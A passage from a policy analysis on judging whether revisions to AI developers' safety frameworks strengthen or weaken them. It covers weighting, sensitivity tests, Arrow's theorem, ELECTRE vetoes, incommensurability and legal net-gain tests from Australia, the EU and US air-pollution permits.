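There are reasons to expect the awkward pattern. The rules for the gravest dangers tend to have the lowest timing weights. They are also the most expensive to keep, which gives a developer a motive to write exceptions into them. When developers add commitments, they usually choose ones they can start on at once, such as publishing a report. The pattern is also more common among disputed revisions because people don't argue at length about how to weigh changes that are plainly better or plainly worse.

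A wide margin in the count offers only limited protection against reversal. Meta's 70 gains and 11 losses would add up to a weaker framework only if the average loss weighed more than 6.4 times as much as the average gain. That ratio is large, but not absurd for a rule against releasing dangerous models. Google DeepMind's 15 gains and 17 losses would add up to a stronger framework if the average gain weighed just 1.14 times as much as the average loss.

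### Testing a verdict

Since the weights are uncertain, an assessor should vary them and report how often the verdict changes. People who build indices have done this for years, prompted by critics such as Andrea Saltelli, who warned that without rigorous tests an index can be "constructed to tell any story".

The OECD demonstrates the problem with an index of technological achievement in 23 countries. South Korea ranks second or fifth depending on how the weights are chosen. With equal weights, it ranks fifth, ninth or sixteenth depending on the rule for combining the components. The remedy is to vary all the debatable choices together. In each of many trials, a computer randomly picks a method for filling gaps in the data, a way of putting components on a common scale, a component to leave out (if any), a rule for combining components, a method of weighting, and one of twenty experts' sets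 of weights. The trials produce a range of ranks for each country.

The equivalent for a revision is to draw the weights at random, compute the total, and record its sign. Suppose a reader of the invented revision thinks the pause clause's binding force could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 and its timing weight anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, with every value equally likely. The framework comes out stronger whenever the product of the two is less than 0.144, which happens in 55% of draws.

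That result is odd because the midpoints of those ranges are the original estimates, which gave "weaker". It occurs because the totals are lopsided. They reach at most +1.24 when the framework comes out stronger, but can fall to −2.56 when it comes out weaker. The average over all the cases is still −0.06. So the share of weightings on each side is informative only if the assessor also reports the size of the totals.

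The share also depends on how she draws the numbers. Suppose she varies only the pause clause's severity, from 5 to 20. If every value in that range is equally likely, 31% of the draws favor "stronger". If a value between 5 and 10 is as likely as one between 10 and 20, which is arguably more natural for a ratio, the share is 47%. The public can learn very little from a share reported without its ranges, and it should never be presented as the probability that the framework got stronger.

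#### Asking what someone would have to believe

*SMAA* (Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen, 1998) introduced a different technique, stochastic multiobjective acceptability analysis, for groups whose members cannot agree on their priorities or would rather not state them. Instead of asking anyone for weights, it considers all possible weightings and finds those that make each option the best. The share of weightings that rank an option first is its acceptability index. The average of those weightings is its central weight vector, which describes the priorities of a typical supporter of that option.

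For the invented revision, the method considers every way of dividing 100 points among the five changes and treats each division as equally likely. The new version comes out stronger when its two gains together receive more than 50 points, which happens in 31% of the divisions. A typical supporter of the new version gives 32 points to each gain and 12 to each loss, while a typical supporter of the old version gives about 15 and 24.

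These profiles are useful in an argument because a reader who likes the new version can ask herself whether she thinks a public risk report is worth nearly three times as much as a pause clause. If she doesn't, either she has special reasons to doubt the pause clause, which she can state, or she has unknowingly been counting changes instead of weighing them.

But the 31% figure means little by itself. When the method has no information about the weights, the figure mostly reflects the number of items on each side, so it is as easy to inflate as a simple count. If the developer described its risk reports as three separate commitments, the new version would have four gains against three losses, and its share would rise to 66%.

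A little information about the weights helps a lot. Suppose the reader refuses to give any numbers but is sure that the pause clause deserves the most weight of the five original changes. Fewer than 3% of the divisions that agree with her favor the new version. *Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis (SMAA)* (Lahdelma and Salminen, 2010) describes a family of such methods for cases where information about preferences is imprecise or partly missing, as it usually is for people judging safety frameworks.

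#### Sturdy and fragile results

Some results hold up under this kind of testing. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) rates how prepared jurisdictions are for the possibility that AI systems become sentient. Shifting its two largest weights by five percentage points moved at most two jurisdictions into a different tier, and weighting all six categories equally moved one. An extreme change, giving two categories 30% each and the other four 10% each, moved ten.

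Other verdicts change with the weights. *Methodological comparisons for benefit-risk assessment in complex decision-making* weighs the benefits of rimonabant, a weight-loss drug, against its risks. A small adjustment to the weights on either side changed whether the drug or a placebo came out ahead. The weights came from a basic survey of the research team, so the result is weak evidence about the drug, but it illustrates the problem well.

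Judging a revision is more like the drug comparison than the index. An index adds up scores that mostly point the same way, so errors in the weights shift every jurisdiction's total somewhat but leave the ranking largely intact. Judging a revision means subtracting the total for what got weaker from the total for what got stronger, and the closer the two totals are, the more those errors matter.

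### When each criterion only ranks the versions

Some readers will distrust these numbers. They may be willing to say that one version is better on disclosure and another on filters, but not by how much. That is reasonable, and with only two versions they can still choose the one that is better on most criteria, provided they are content to give every criterion an equal vote. There will always be such a version if the number of criteria is odd and none of them is tied.

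The method can fail with three versions. Suppose a developer has published versions 1, 2 and 3, and a reader ranks them on three criteria.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Filters against misuse | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Limits on training | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Version 2 is better than version 1 on disclosure and filters, and version 3 is better than version 2 on disclosure and limits on training. Each revision therefore improves the framework on two of the three criteria. But version 1 is better than version 3 on filters and limits on training, which is also two of the three. The developer could truthfully announce two improvements in a row and still end up with a framework that is worse than version 1 by the same test.

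The OECD describes the same pattern, with countries instead of versions, as "an unsolvable ranking problem". Awarding points for position does not solve it, because with two points for first place, one for second and none for third, every version gets a total of three.

Points also have a defect of their own, because removing the last-placed option can reverse the order of the rest. In another of the OECD's examples, an assessor ranks four countries on seven indicators, and country a gets 13 points, b gets 12, c gets 11 and d gets 6. If the assessor drops d and scores the remaining three again on the same rankings, c gets 8, b gets 7 and a gets 6. A reader who scored framework versions this way could reverse her ranking by excluding an early draft.

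Cycles are not very common with so few versions. If three versions were ranked at random on each of three criteria, one case in eighteen would produce a cycle. But the chance rises with more versions and more criteria, and Anthropic alone has published nine versions. A reviewer should therefore compare the latest version directly with the one that people first relied on, rather than infer the answer from a chain of separate verdicts.

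A weighted sum cannot produce a cycle if the weights stay fixed, because the change from version 1 to version 3 is the sum of the two steps. But timing weights change as the danger gets closer. Suppose a developer drops a clause whose binding force and severity multiply to 3 when its timing weight is 0.3, a loss of 0.9, and adds a safeguard worth 1.0. The verdict is "stronger", by 0.1. A year later, with the danger much closer, the developer adds another safeguard worth 0.2, and the verdict is "stronger" again. By then the dropped clause would have had a timing weight of 0.8 and been worth 2.4. Measured with the later weights, the two revisions together lower the framework's total by 1.2. Both verdicts were correct when they were made, but the framework is now weaker than if the developer had never revised it.

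### Arrow's theorem

A better voting rule would not rescue the reader who only ranks. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for turning several rankings into one consistent ranking can meet four modest conditions. His subject was voters, but criteria can take their place. For framework versions, the conditions are:

- The rule must work for any combination of rankings.
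- If every criterion ranks one version above another, the overall ranking must do so too.
- The overall order of two versions must depend only on how the criteria rank those two.
- No single criterion may settle every comparison in which it prefers one version to another.

Majority voting fails because it can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. Awarding points for position violates the third condition, as the example of country d showed.

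In *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (2011), the philosopher Samir Okasha applied Arrow's theorem to the choice between scientific theories. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, had argued that scientists judge theories by several criteria, such as accuracy, simplicity and scope, and that there are many acceptable ways to weigh them. Okasha observed that if the criteria only rank the theories, the theorem implies that no way is acceptable.

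Okasha considers several ways to avoid the theorem's result, and some suit safety frameworks better than others. The easiest is to compare only two options, since the theorem does not apply to two. Okasha considers this inadequate for science, where researchers often have many models to choose from, but it is adequate for a net verdict on one revision, which compares only two texts. The theorem becomes a problem when someone ranks a series of versions or a dozen developers.

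Another option is to give up the fourth condition and let one criterion decide, using the others only to break ties. Putting extinction risk first is one such rule. Okasha objects to the scientific equivalent, which always puts fit with the data first, because data contain errors and the theory that fits best may be fitting those errors. The same objection applies to extinction risk, where the estimates are the least reliable of all.

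A third possibility is to deny that every combination of rankings can occur. For instance, if stronger disclosure always came with weaker limits on training, some combinations would be impossible, and the rule would not have to handle them. Critics of Okasha have argued that in some famous scientific cases the criteria could rank the rival theories in only a few ways. The rankings of frameworks don't seem to be limited like this, since a developer can strengthen or weaken almost any clause without changing the others.

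The most promising solution comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that Arrow's rule fails because it has too little information. Rankings leave out how much better one option is than another. But Okasha stresses that adding this for each criterion separately is not enough, because the reader must also be able to compare across criteria and say, for example, that the gain in disclosure is smaller than the loss in limits on training.

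The weighted sum makes this comparison by expressing every change as expected harm. This common scale, which looked like a questionable assumption, also makes a consistent ranking possible. It is probably easier to defend here than in science, because filters, pauses and the security of model weights are all meant to prevent harm, whereas a theory's simplicity and accuracy have no obvious unit in common. It is harder to defend for the developer's honesty, which matters to many people for reasons other than the harm it prevents.

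A reader who can't use a numerical scale might instead use grades, such as "poor", "adequate" and "good", that mean the same thing on every criterion. Boyer Kassem (2026) pursues this idea for scientific theories in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*. Grades carry more information than rankings, because a version can rank first on a criterion and still be poor on it.

Sen's solution has a drawback, which Okasha acknowledges. Once a reader allows comparisons across criteria, a great many rules satisfy the remaining conditions, and the theorem gives no basis for choosing among them. This replaces Arrow's problem of having no acceptable rule with Kuhn's problem of having too many. The reversals in the invented revision are an example of Kuhn's problem. Two reasonable people can give the pause clause timing weights of 0.45 and 0.55, and they will disagree about whether the framework got stronger.

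Kuhn did not conclude that all choices were equally good, and readers of safety frameworks should not either. If a revision strengthens some commitments and weakens none, it is stronger overall under any set of positive weights. Anthropic's version 3.2 only added commitments, so it was stronger than version 3.1 regardless of how much weight a reader gives to pauses.

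## Losses that gains may not be able to offset

In a weighted sum, enough gains can make up for any loss. GovAI's Williams and Freund follow the same logic when they write that Anthropic introduced Risk Reports and a Roadmap in version 3.0 "to compensate" for dropping its pause commitment and loosening other promises. But gains may not offset the loss of a safeguard if other safeguards need it to work, or if no developer should be free to trade it away. The gains and losses may also be impossible to rank against each other. And if additions can always make up for a removal, a developer can add commitments for that purpose.

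### Safeguards that work only together

A test for dangerous abilities protects people only if someone acts on the result. If the test detects a danger with probability e, and a finding leads to action with probability c, the probability of protection is e × c.

Suppose a developer improves its tests and publishes the results, but removes the rule that a bad result halts development.

| | Old version | New version | Change |
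|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catching the danger (e) | 0.50 | 0.95 | +0.45 |
| Chance that a finding leads to action (c) | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| Sum | 1.10 | 1.15 | +0.05 |
| Protection (e × c) | 0.30 | 0.19 | −0.11 |

The sum of the two scores rises slightly, although protection has fallen by more than a third. No improvement in testing could make up for this loss, because even a perfect test would give protection of only 1 × 0.20 = 0.20.

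Measuring each change by the protection it adds doesn't solve the problem if the reader judges the changes one at a time. Compared with the old version, the better test alone adds 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.27, and losing the rule alone subtracts 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20. The total of +0.07 is wrong because it calculates the better test's benefit using the old rate of action, which no longer applies after the revision. Scoring the two as a single change gives the correct total of −0.11. A gain elsewhere in the framework could still offset that loss, so the example shows only that linked safeguards should be scored together.

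Losing a safeguard can also matter less when another does the same job. If two independent filters each stop 90% of attacks, together they stop 99%, so removing one lowers protection by nine percentage points, while removing a sole filter would lower it by ninety. An assessor who marks a revision down heavily for removing a safeguard that others rely on should be equally willing to give little weight to the loss of a redundant one.

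Anthropic's version 3.0 seems to break the link between finding a danger and having to act on it. Under version 2.2, a finding that security was inadequate could oblige the company to pause training or delete a model's weights. GovAI notes that Anthropic can now use a Risk Report to signal that it considers the industry's overall risk unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed. Not every change improved the chance of noticing danger, either. Zhu found that Anthropic dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards but had no clear threshold yet, and that it didn't mention this in its account of the revision.

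A defender can reply that published findings create consequences from outside. Regulators, customers or staff may force a developer to act when it would not have done so by itself. If they do this in a fraction r of such cases, protection becomes:

*e × (c + (1 − c) × r)*

With the new version's figures, this returns to 0.30 when r is about 0.145. Outsiders would then have to force the developer to act in only about one case in seven, assuming they never did so under the old version. Williams and Freund are probably right that a worrying report would provoke less reaction than a pause, but even a much weaker reaction could make up the difference.

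Outsiders have to learn of the danger in time, though, and a report published every three to six months may come too late. There is little evidence so far. Anthropic's pause on general releases in November 2026 soon followed its disclosure about the research threshold, as a defender would predict. But nobody has shown that the disclosure caused the pause, and Anthropic did not make the disclosure in a Risk Report.

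### Floors and vetoes

Some readers think certain losses should prevent a revised framework from counting as stronger, however much the developer adds elsewhere. One way to apply this view is a floor, which sets a minimum on one criterion that a framework must meet to count as stronger. Another is a veto, which limits how far a revision may lower a framework on one criterion. For instance, a reader might hold that a revision cannot make a framework stronger if it removes every condition for halting development.

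ELECTRE, a family of decision methods dating from the 1960s, builds vetoes into the comparison. Figueira, Greco and colleagues (2010), in *Electre Methods*, illustrate the idea with two options scored out of ten on four equally weighted criteria. Their numbers could easily describe two versions of a safety framework:

| Criterion | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Public reports | 8.3 | 9.5 |
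| Filters against misuse | 8.3 | 9.5 |
| Security | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| Limits on training | 8.5 | 5.4 |
| Average | 8.100 | 8.125 |

The new version's average score is 0.025 higher, even though its limits on training are far weaker. Under ELECTRE, the new version counts as at least as good as the old one only if it passes two tests. The criteria that support this claim must carry enough of the total weight, and no criterion may oppose it too strongly. If the required majority is 70%, the new version passes the first test, because three of the four criteria support it. If the veto threshold is three points, it fails the second, because it scores 3.1 points lower on limits on training.

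The assessor then runs the same tests for the old version. In the example, differences of up to one point are ignored and differences of two points or more count in full. The old version scores 1.2 points lower on both reports and filters, so it loses a fifth of each criterion's vote. It keeps 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.90 of the total weight and no veto applies, so it comes out ahead. (Figueira and colleagues give the total as 0.80, apparently an addition error, which doesn't affect the result.) Because the weights work as votes rather than rates of exchange, a small improvement on three criteria doesn't offset a large loss on the fourth.

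Under a veto, a new version that loses 3.1 points fails, even though a loss of 2.9 would pass. The ELECTRE III variant replaces this yes-or-no answer with a credibility score from 0 to 1, but the score still drops fairly sharply near the threshold. With 75% support, the new version's credibility would be 0.75 after a loss of 2.7 points, 0.30 after a loss of 2.9, and zero after a loss of 3. Few people judging a clause about pausing could tell a loss of 2.7 from a loss of 3.

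#### Who sets the floor

Figueira and colleagues say that weights and veto thresholds have no "true value", and that the analyst constructs them with the decision-maker. That is fine when a company is choosing a warehouse, because the company's preferences are the ones that matter. But a safety framework is supposed to protect people outside the company, who have no say in its thresholds.

A developer that sets its own minimum standard may set a low one. xAI's framework of December 2025 set its criterion for deploying a system as a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie. Zhu found that by June 2026 xAI had replaced this with a general standard of acceptable risk that contained no number. Anthropic sets a more demanding minimum. The company promises to keep at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological weapons thresholds, whatever its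 rivals do. But GovAI finds it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not meet that minimum.

Critics may be tempted to attach a veto to whichever clause a developer has just removed. An assessor can guard against this by publishing her vetoes before the revision appears, and she should keep them few. If she attached one to each of ten criteria, and a typical revision had an independent 10% chance of triggering each, about 65% of revisions would fail. Since vetoes can only count against change, a long list would protect the old text even if it was poor.

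Anyone defending a veto has to explain why a finite loss should block every possible gain. The most convincing explanation is that estimates of what would offset the loss may be wrong. A reader may accept that a pause clause has finite value but distrust all such estimates, especially if the developer chooses the replacement. Her veto is then a precaution, and she should lift it if good evidence appears. This rule is also milder than giving extinction absolute priority, because it applies only to large losses.

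Failing a veto doesn't prove that the framework became weaker. If the new version had also gained more than three points on some criterion, the old version would have failed a veto too, and ELECTRE would class the two as incomparable.

### What all reasonable weightings share

Dominance avoids these difficulties. If one version is at least as strong as the other on every point and stronger on some, judging it stronger overall requires no weights or vetoes. But dominance seldom applies, and it settles only one of the twelve revisions that Zhu traced in full. In that revision, xAI made a single material change to its draft framework in February 2025, and that change weakened it. Each of the other eleven contains at least one loss and one gain, if additions count as gains.

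Amartya Sen (2016) argues in *Reason and Justice* that people can complete their reasoning about a choice without ranking every pair of options. They can assert the comparisons on which all reasonable weightings agree and leave the rest unranked. He notes that Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft would probably have disagreed about the place of markets in a good society, but both could firmly support abolishing slavery.

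The same approach works for a revision. Suppose a developer makes four equal gains and one loss, and reasonable readers think the loss matters between half as much and three times as much as each gain. The total then lies between 4 − 3 = +1 and 4 − 0.5 = +3.5, so they can all call the framework stronger. With only two gains, the total would lie between −1 and +1.5, and they should give no net verdict. The method becomes a dominance test if readers allow every positive weight, and an ordinary weighted sum if they allow only one set of weights.

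Someone still has to decide which weightings are reasonable. If one reader insists that the loss could matter five times as much as each gain, readers can't reach a shared verdict even on the revision with four gains. The approach has people debate the limits on the weights instead of the exact weights. This is still progress, because people who can't agree on whether a pause clause is worth three reports or eight may well agree that it's worth more than one. In economics, Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026) argue in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness* that partial rankings like these can give practical answers in areas such as pandemic response, where people disagree about how much inequality matters.

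Sen also distinguishes an optimal option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal one, meaning that no available option is better. If readers can't rank two versions, neither is optimal, but both may be maximal. If Anthropic could have kept the old commitments and added the new reports, its version 3.0 was not maximal, and a reader can conclude this without deciding whether it was stronger than version 2.2.

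### Is "mixed" a finding or an evasion?

When no verdict holds under all reasonable weightings, assessors tend to call the revision "mixed". "Mixed" could mean the two versions are about equal, that nobody knows which is stronger, or neither.

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that some options are neither better, worse nor equal. His example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* recounts, is a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly better legal career would have to beat the musical one, and it doesn't seem to. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. Applied to an old framework with a pause clause and a new one with public reports, it runs as follows:

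1. Neither version is stronger than the other.
2. Adding a yearly emergency drill to the old version would make it stronger than it was.
3. The old version with the drill would still not be stronger than the new version.

Conclusion: the original versions are not equally strong either, because anything stronger than one of two equals must be stronger than the other.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise, usually premise 1. One objection is that one version may be stronger even though nobody has the evidence to tell which. Others, including the philosopher John Broome, attribute the difficulty of ranking the versions to vagueness. "Bald" has borderline cases that counting hairs can't settle, and "stronger overall" may have them too. On this view, premise 1 is not true, because it is indeterminate which version is stronger.

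Ruth Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, distinguishes incomparability from both this kind of indeterminacy and parity. Two things are on a par if they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equal. Chang argues for parity using Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, from Michelangelo down to one who is plainly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. If one small step can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Michelangelo must also be comparable with Mozart.

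A reader could do the same with a framework by deleting one sentence at a time from the new version until it is clearly weaker than the old one. The assumption about small steps is the doubtful part. Removing enough grains from a heap leaves something that is no longer a heap, even though removing any single grain never seems to make that difference.

Each explanation gives "mixed" a different meaning.

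| Explanation | What "mixed" means | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One version may be stronger, but nobody knows which | Evidence, such as what the developer does when a trigger comes |
| Vagueness | The case is on the border of "stronger" | A more exact definition |
| Parity | The versions are comparable, but neither stronger nor equal | A choice that the chooser then stands by |
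| Incomparability | No ranking of any kind holds | Nothing |

Expected harm is a quantity, so one version of a framework probably carries more of it than the other, and an assessor who calls a revision "mixed" on that measure mostly doesn't know which version is worse. It is more plausible that the versions can't be ranked when the assessor is also judging whether the developer kept its promises to people who relied on it, because there is no obvious number of averted deaths that equals a broken promise.

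Raz gives a reason to think that some goods cannot be traded in this way. Most people would be indignant at an offer of money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thinks that part of having companionship is refusing to put a price on it. A promise may be similar. If a company thinks it may exchange each commitment for anything of equal value, it has given its staff something less than a promise. Chang objects that Raz's account makes incomparability depend on social conventions. The conventions for safety frameworks are unsettled, since developers have always said that they would revise the frameworks.

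Sen's distinction between tentative and assertive incompleteness is the best way to tell whether a claim that two options can't be ranked is a finding or an evasion. An incomplete ranking is tentative if more information or thought could complete it, and assertive if it would stay incomplete even with both. In his example of the assertive kind, a man can prevent either the destruction of the ancient city of Nineveh, which would kill no one, or the murder of a thousand people elsewhere. Sen thinks the man could reason as well as anyone can and still not be able to rank the two. GovAI's conditional verdict on version 3.0 is tentative, because later events could settle it.

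A verdict of "mixed" can mean that the two versions are almost equal or that they are hard to rank. Either can be an honest finding if the assessor says which she means. The verdict is an evasion if she could name the missing evidence but doesn't, or if she has a view but doesn't want to defend it. One way to tell which meaning applies is to ask what repair would make the new version stronger than the old one. If restoring the emergency drills would be enough, she thinks the versions are almost equal and should say so. If even restoring half the pause clause would leave her undecided, the versions are far from equal, and she should explain why they are so hard to rank.

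A regulator may have to act before anyone can rank the versions. Sen recalls Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved because it could not decide which of two haystacks was better, even though either was a reasonable choice and starving was not.

Several revisions that are each judged "mixed" can add up to a plainly weaker framework. Suppose a developer replaces a pause clause with public reports, then two years later replaces the reports with a pause clause weaker than the original. Assessors may be right to call each change mixed, but the developer ends up with only a weaker version of the clause it started with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem for someone who keeps switching between law and music. Broome responds that switching back need not be irrational if the person repudiates the earlier choice. A developer could do this by admitting that the first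 swap was a mistake.

### Gaming by cheap additions

If every loss has a finite weight and every addition has a positive one, a developer can offset any loss by adding enough provisions. Suppose removing a pause clause lowers a framework's score by 1.50 and each minor reporting duty raises it by 0.05. Thirty such duties would cancel the loss, and a thirty-first would give the revised framework a higher score than the original.

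Some features of real revisions fit this pattern. Meta weakened its rule against releasing high-risk models in the same revision that added 57 commitments. GovAI observes that the contents of Anthropic's Risk Reports are broadly consistent with what California and the EU already expect developers to report. To that extent, the new duty to produce these reports added little work, because Anthropic would have had to produce much of the material anyway. In its first framework, OpenAI committed to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models. Zhu found only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation in the second, and none of the changelog's twelve items mentions the difference.

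Zhu considers two sociological explanations for what developers leave out of their accounts. The first is from Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger and described how specialists can each see their own part of a problem while nobody sees the whole. That would explain gaps in a changelog, but not why the gaps favor the developer. The second explanation, decoupling, is that organizations show outsiders a formal structure that differs from what they do. A company would then describe what it adds more readily than what it loosens, which would explain why the gaps favor it. Zhu prefers this explanation but draws no conclusion about intent. The difference in what developers disclose also nearly disappears if a partial mention counts as disclosure.

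Other evidence suggests that developers were not using additions to hide losses. In each of the six revisions with the most losses, the developer added fewer than half as many commitments as it weakened, removed or relocated. A company trying to hide losses this way would presumably have added more commitments and publicized them, but developers fully identified only a minority of additions in their accounts of the revisions. Meta also stated the change to its release rule in its changelog, and Anthropic explained at length why it was dropping the pause.

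Some of the additions were substantial. According to GovAI, no other leading developer explains its decisions to proceed in as structured a way as Anthropic does in its Risk Reports. Meta's new framework covers loss of control, which its old one did not. Some changes may also be due to legal requirements. In its changelog, Microsoft attributes its new, looser review schedule to regulatory obligations.

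The public record doesn't show that any developer has padded a revision with minor duties to win a favorable verdict. But few people have issued formal verdicts on whether a framework is stronger or weaker overall, so developers have had little reason to pad. If regulators or investors began to rely on such verdicts, developers would have more reason to exploit a rule that thirty-one minor duties could satisfy.

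An assessor can make it harder for many small additions to offset a large loss, without banning offsets. She can value each addition by what it contributes once the others are in place, as with the duplicate filters. If the first new reporting duty is worth 0.05 and each further one is worth half as much as the one before, their total never reaches 0.10, so they cannot offset the loss of 1.50. She should apply this discount only to additions that serve the same purpose. If a developer adds a report, a filter and a new risk domain, which do different things, halving the value of each in turn would penalize it for being thorough.

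## Legal tests that net gains against losses

An employer can offer cheap benefits in exchange for cutting weekend pay, much as an AI developer could add minor reporting duties to make up for removing a pause clause. Australian law on workplace agreements, European law on temporary workers and American law on air pollution all have to reach a single overall judgment on such mixtures of gains and losses, and each limits which gains can offset which losses.

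### Pay and conditions in Australia

In Australia, an award sets the minimum pay and conditions for an industry. An employer can negotiate an enterprise agreement that departs from the award, but a national tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, must approve it. Under the test in *Loaded Rates Agreements* (2018), the Commission's decision on five such agreements, each worker and anyone the employer might hire must be "better off overall" than under the award.

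The test requires each worker to be better off overall, so a worker's gain on one term can make up for that worker's loss on another, but not for a different worker's loss. If an agreement gave 99 workers an extra A$1,000 a year and left one worker A$500 worse off, the workforce would gain a net A$98,500 and the agreement would still fail. The tribunal can approve a failing agreement in exceptional circumstances, such as a short-term business crisis, but that agreement's nominal term cannot exceed two years.

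The best-known dispute concerned the supermarket chain Coles. Its agreement set a higher hourly rate than the award but lower extra pay for evenings, weekends and public holidays. An employee, Duncan Hart, appealed against its approval. The Fair Work Commission (2016) examined nine rosters, two of them Hart's own. Coles's own accountant calculated that wages fell short of the award on all nine, by between A$142 and A$3,506 a year. Hart's side had picked the workers who seemed to lose most, and the tribunal accepted that others might not lose at all, but the worst cases were decisive because the test protects each worker.

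Coles replied that other benefits made up the difference, so the tribunal had to decide how to value benefits that many workers would never use. The agreement offered leave for giving blood and for serving in the defence reserves. Coles wanted to credit every worker with half the value of taking each kind of leave once a year. The tribunal found no evidence for that figure and noted that some people cannot give blood or join the reserves. It said that if it had to assume a rate of use for such benefits, the rate should be much less than 10% a year. For a day's leave worth A$200, that means a credit of under A$20 instead of the A$100 Coles proposed.

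Coles gave a 15-minute rest break, another apparent gain over the award's 10 minutes, but only on shifts of more than four hours. Four of the six shifts on one of Hart's rosters lasted exactly four hours and so did not qualify.

A consultant for Coles also valued benefits such as help with study and caring at A$1,429 to A$7,238 a year per roster. At face value, these benefits alone would have outweighed the lost wages on seven of the nine rosters. The tribunal called the values excessive because it thought the agreement would make only a minor difference to, for example, whether a student finished a degree. The reasoning behind binding force is similar, in that a promise counts only for what it changes.

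The tribunal invited Coles to promise extra pay for the workers who lost out, but Coles did not, and the tribunal quashed the agreement's approval. The agreement covered about 77,500 people, according to the law firm Hall & Wilcox's *Major Australian retailer struggles to give employees ‘better off overall’*.

#### From a checklist to a global assessment

In 2023 the Australian government amended the law to make clear that the test is a global assessment, not a line-by-line comparison. The amendment changed the tribunal's practice more than the legal principle. Mondaq's *BOOT appraisal* describes an earlier ruling in which the tribunal had already confirmed the global approach, and the Coles judgment also used that approach.

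Even a global assessment has to start with a list of gains and losses, though, and the list can come to dominate it. When a security company applied for approval in 2017, the tribunal's staff calculated that a full-time day worker on the lowest grade would earn A$14.50 a week more than under the award. They weighed this against a dozen possible reductions, including three days' notice of rosters instead of seven. Employers often had to answer such concerns with written promises. In *Better Off Overall Test*, the government's employment department, DEWR, blamed this complexity for slow approvals and thought it might have discouraged bargaining.

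Since June 2023 the tribunal has had to consider only patterns of work that are reasonably foreseeable at the business. It must give primary consideration to any view the employer and the unions share, but it still makes its own assessment. It can amend an agreement that fails the test, and Pallot, Tallboys and colleagues report that it has begun to do so. It can also reopen an approved agreement if it had not considered some way of working.

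A worker's pay need not exceed the award every week. Chambers' *green light given to helpful pay reconciliation clauses in enterprise agreements* describes how the Commonwealth Bank promised to compare each worker's pay with the award every six months and pay any shortfall plus 5%, so a worker who had fallen A$400 behind would receive A$420. The tribunal accepted this because regular shortfalls were unlikely and the extra 5% compensated for the wait.

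### Temporary workers in Europe

In 1999 European unions and employers agreed on minimum protections for workers on fixed-term contracts, and an EU directive made them binding on member states. Under one clause, carrying out the agreement is not a valid ground for reducing the "general level of protection" of these workers. A country may therefore weaken one protection if the general level does not fall. It may also lower the general level for a purpose unrelated to the agreement.

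In the leading case, fourteen people in Greece sued two local authorities over contracts that had ended. The Greek court read a 1920 law as allowing a fixed-term contract to become permanent if it met a permanent need. A 2004 decree largely ended such conversions in the public sector and gave no protection to workers on a first or only contract. In return, it required an objective reason for successive contracts and generally limited them to three contracts and 24 months in total.

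In *Angelidaki & Ors* (2009), the Court of Justice of the European Communities asked how many workers had lost protection under a Greek decree and what protection the decree had added. If public employees on a first or only contract were not a "significant proportion" of the country's fixed-term workers, their loss would not lower the general level of protection. The decree's limits on successive contracts could offset the loss of permanent status, but only to the extent that they were new to Greek law. The court left both questions to the Greek courts.

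That last condition would be useful for judging safety frameworks, because a developer can present an existing duty as an addition. Under the same rule, Anthropic's Risk Reports could not offset any losses to the extent that they repeat what California and the EU already expect.

A year later, in *Francesca Sorge v Poste Italiane SpA* (2010), the Court of Justice of the European Union applied the same reasoning to a case against Italy's postal service, which had hired Sorge in 2004 on a fixed-term contract to cover for absent staff. A 1962 law had required contracts for replacement workers to name the absent worker and give the reason for the replacement, but a 2001 decree dropped this requirement. The court noted that replacement workers were only one category of fixed-term worker, and that the decree required written reasons for all fixed-term contracts, whereas the old law had required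 them only for replacements. The decree would be allowed if the category was small enough or if the new requirement sufficiently offset the loss, which the national court again had to decide.

The rule has limited force because, even if the Italian court had found a forbidden reduction, it could not have set the decree aside on that ground. It could only have interpreted Italian law as consistently with the agreement as possible. But new safeguards cannot justify falling below the agreement's own minimum, which requires every country to have at least one of three listed measures against the abuse of successive contracts, or an equivalent.

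Counting the people affected can also hide a severe loss. If 2% of temporary workers lost all their protection, the general level of protection might count as unchanged under the European approach, whereas in Australia one such worker could be enough to block an agreement. The European approach would work badly for safety frameworks, because a clause about the most capable models may apply to very few models but cover most of the danger.

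### Air pollution in the United States

In the United States, the owner of a large industrial plant needs a permit before making a change that would significantly increase pollution. The permit requires the best available controls, so owners have good reason to avoid needing one. The program is called New Source Review, and *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), contains its rules for areas that meet air quality standards.

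The owner first calculates how much the project itself would add. For nitrogen oxides, an increase is significant at 40 US tons a year, or about 36 tonnes. If the project reaches that figure, the owner adds the plant's other recent increases in the same pollutant and subtracts its recent decreases. The project needs the permit only if this net total is significant too.

Suppose a cement works plans a new kiln that would emit 60 tonnes of nitrogen oxides a year.

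| Change | Tonnes a year | Does it count? | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kiln | +60 | Yes | 60 |
| Generator added three years ago | +8 | Yes | 68 |
| Boiler closed two years ago, with a legal bar on reopening | −35 | Yes | 33 |
| Cleaner burners fitted nine years ago | −30 | No, too old | 33 |
| Informal plan to run a furnace less | −15 | No, unenforceable | 33 |
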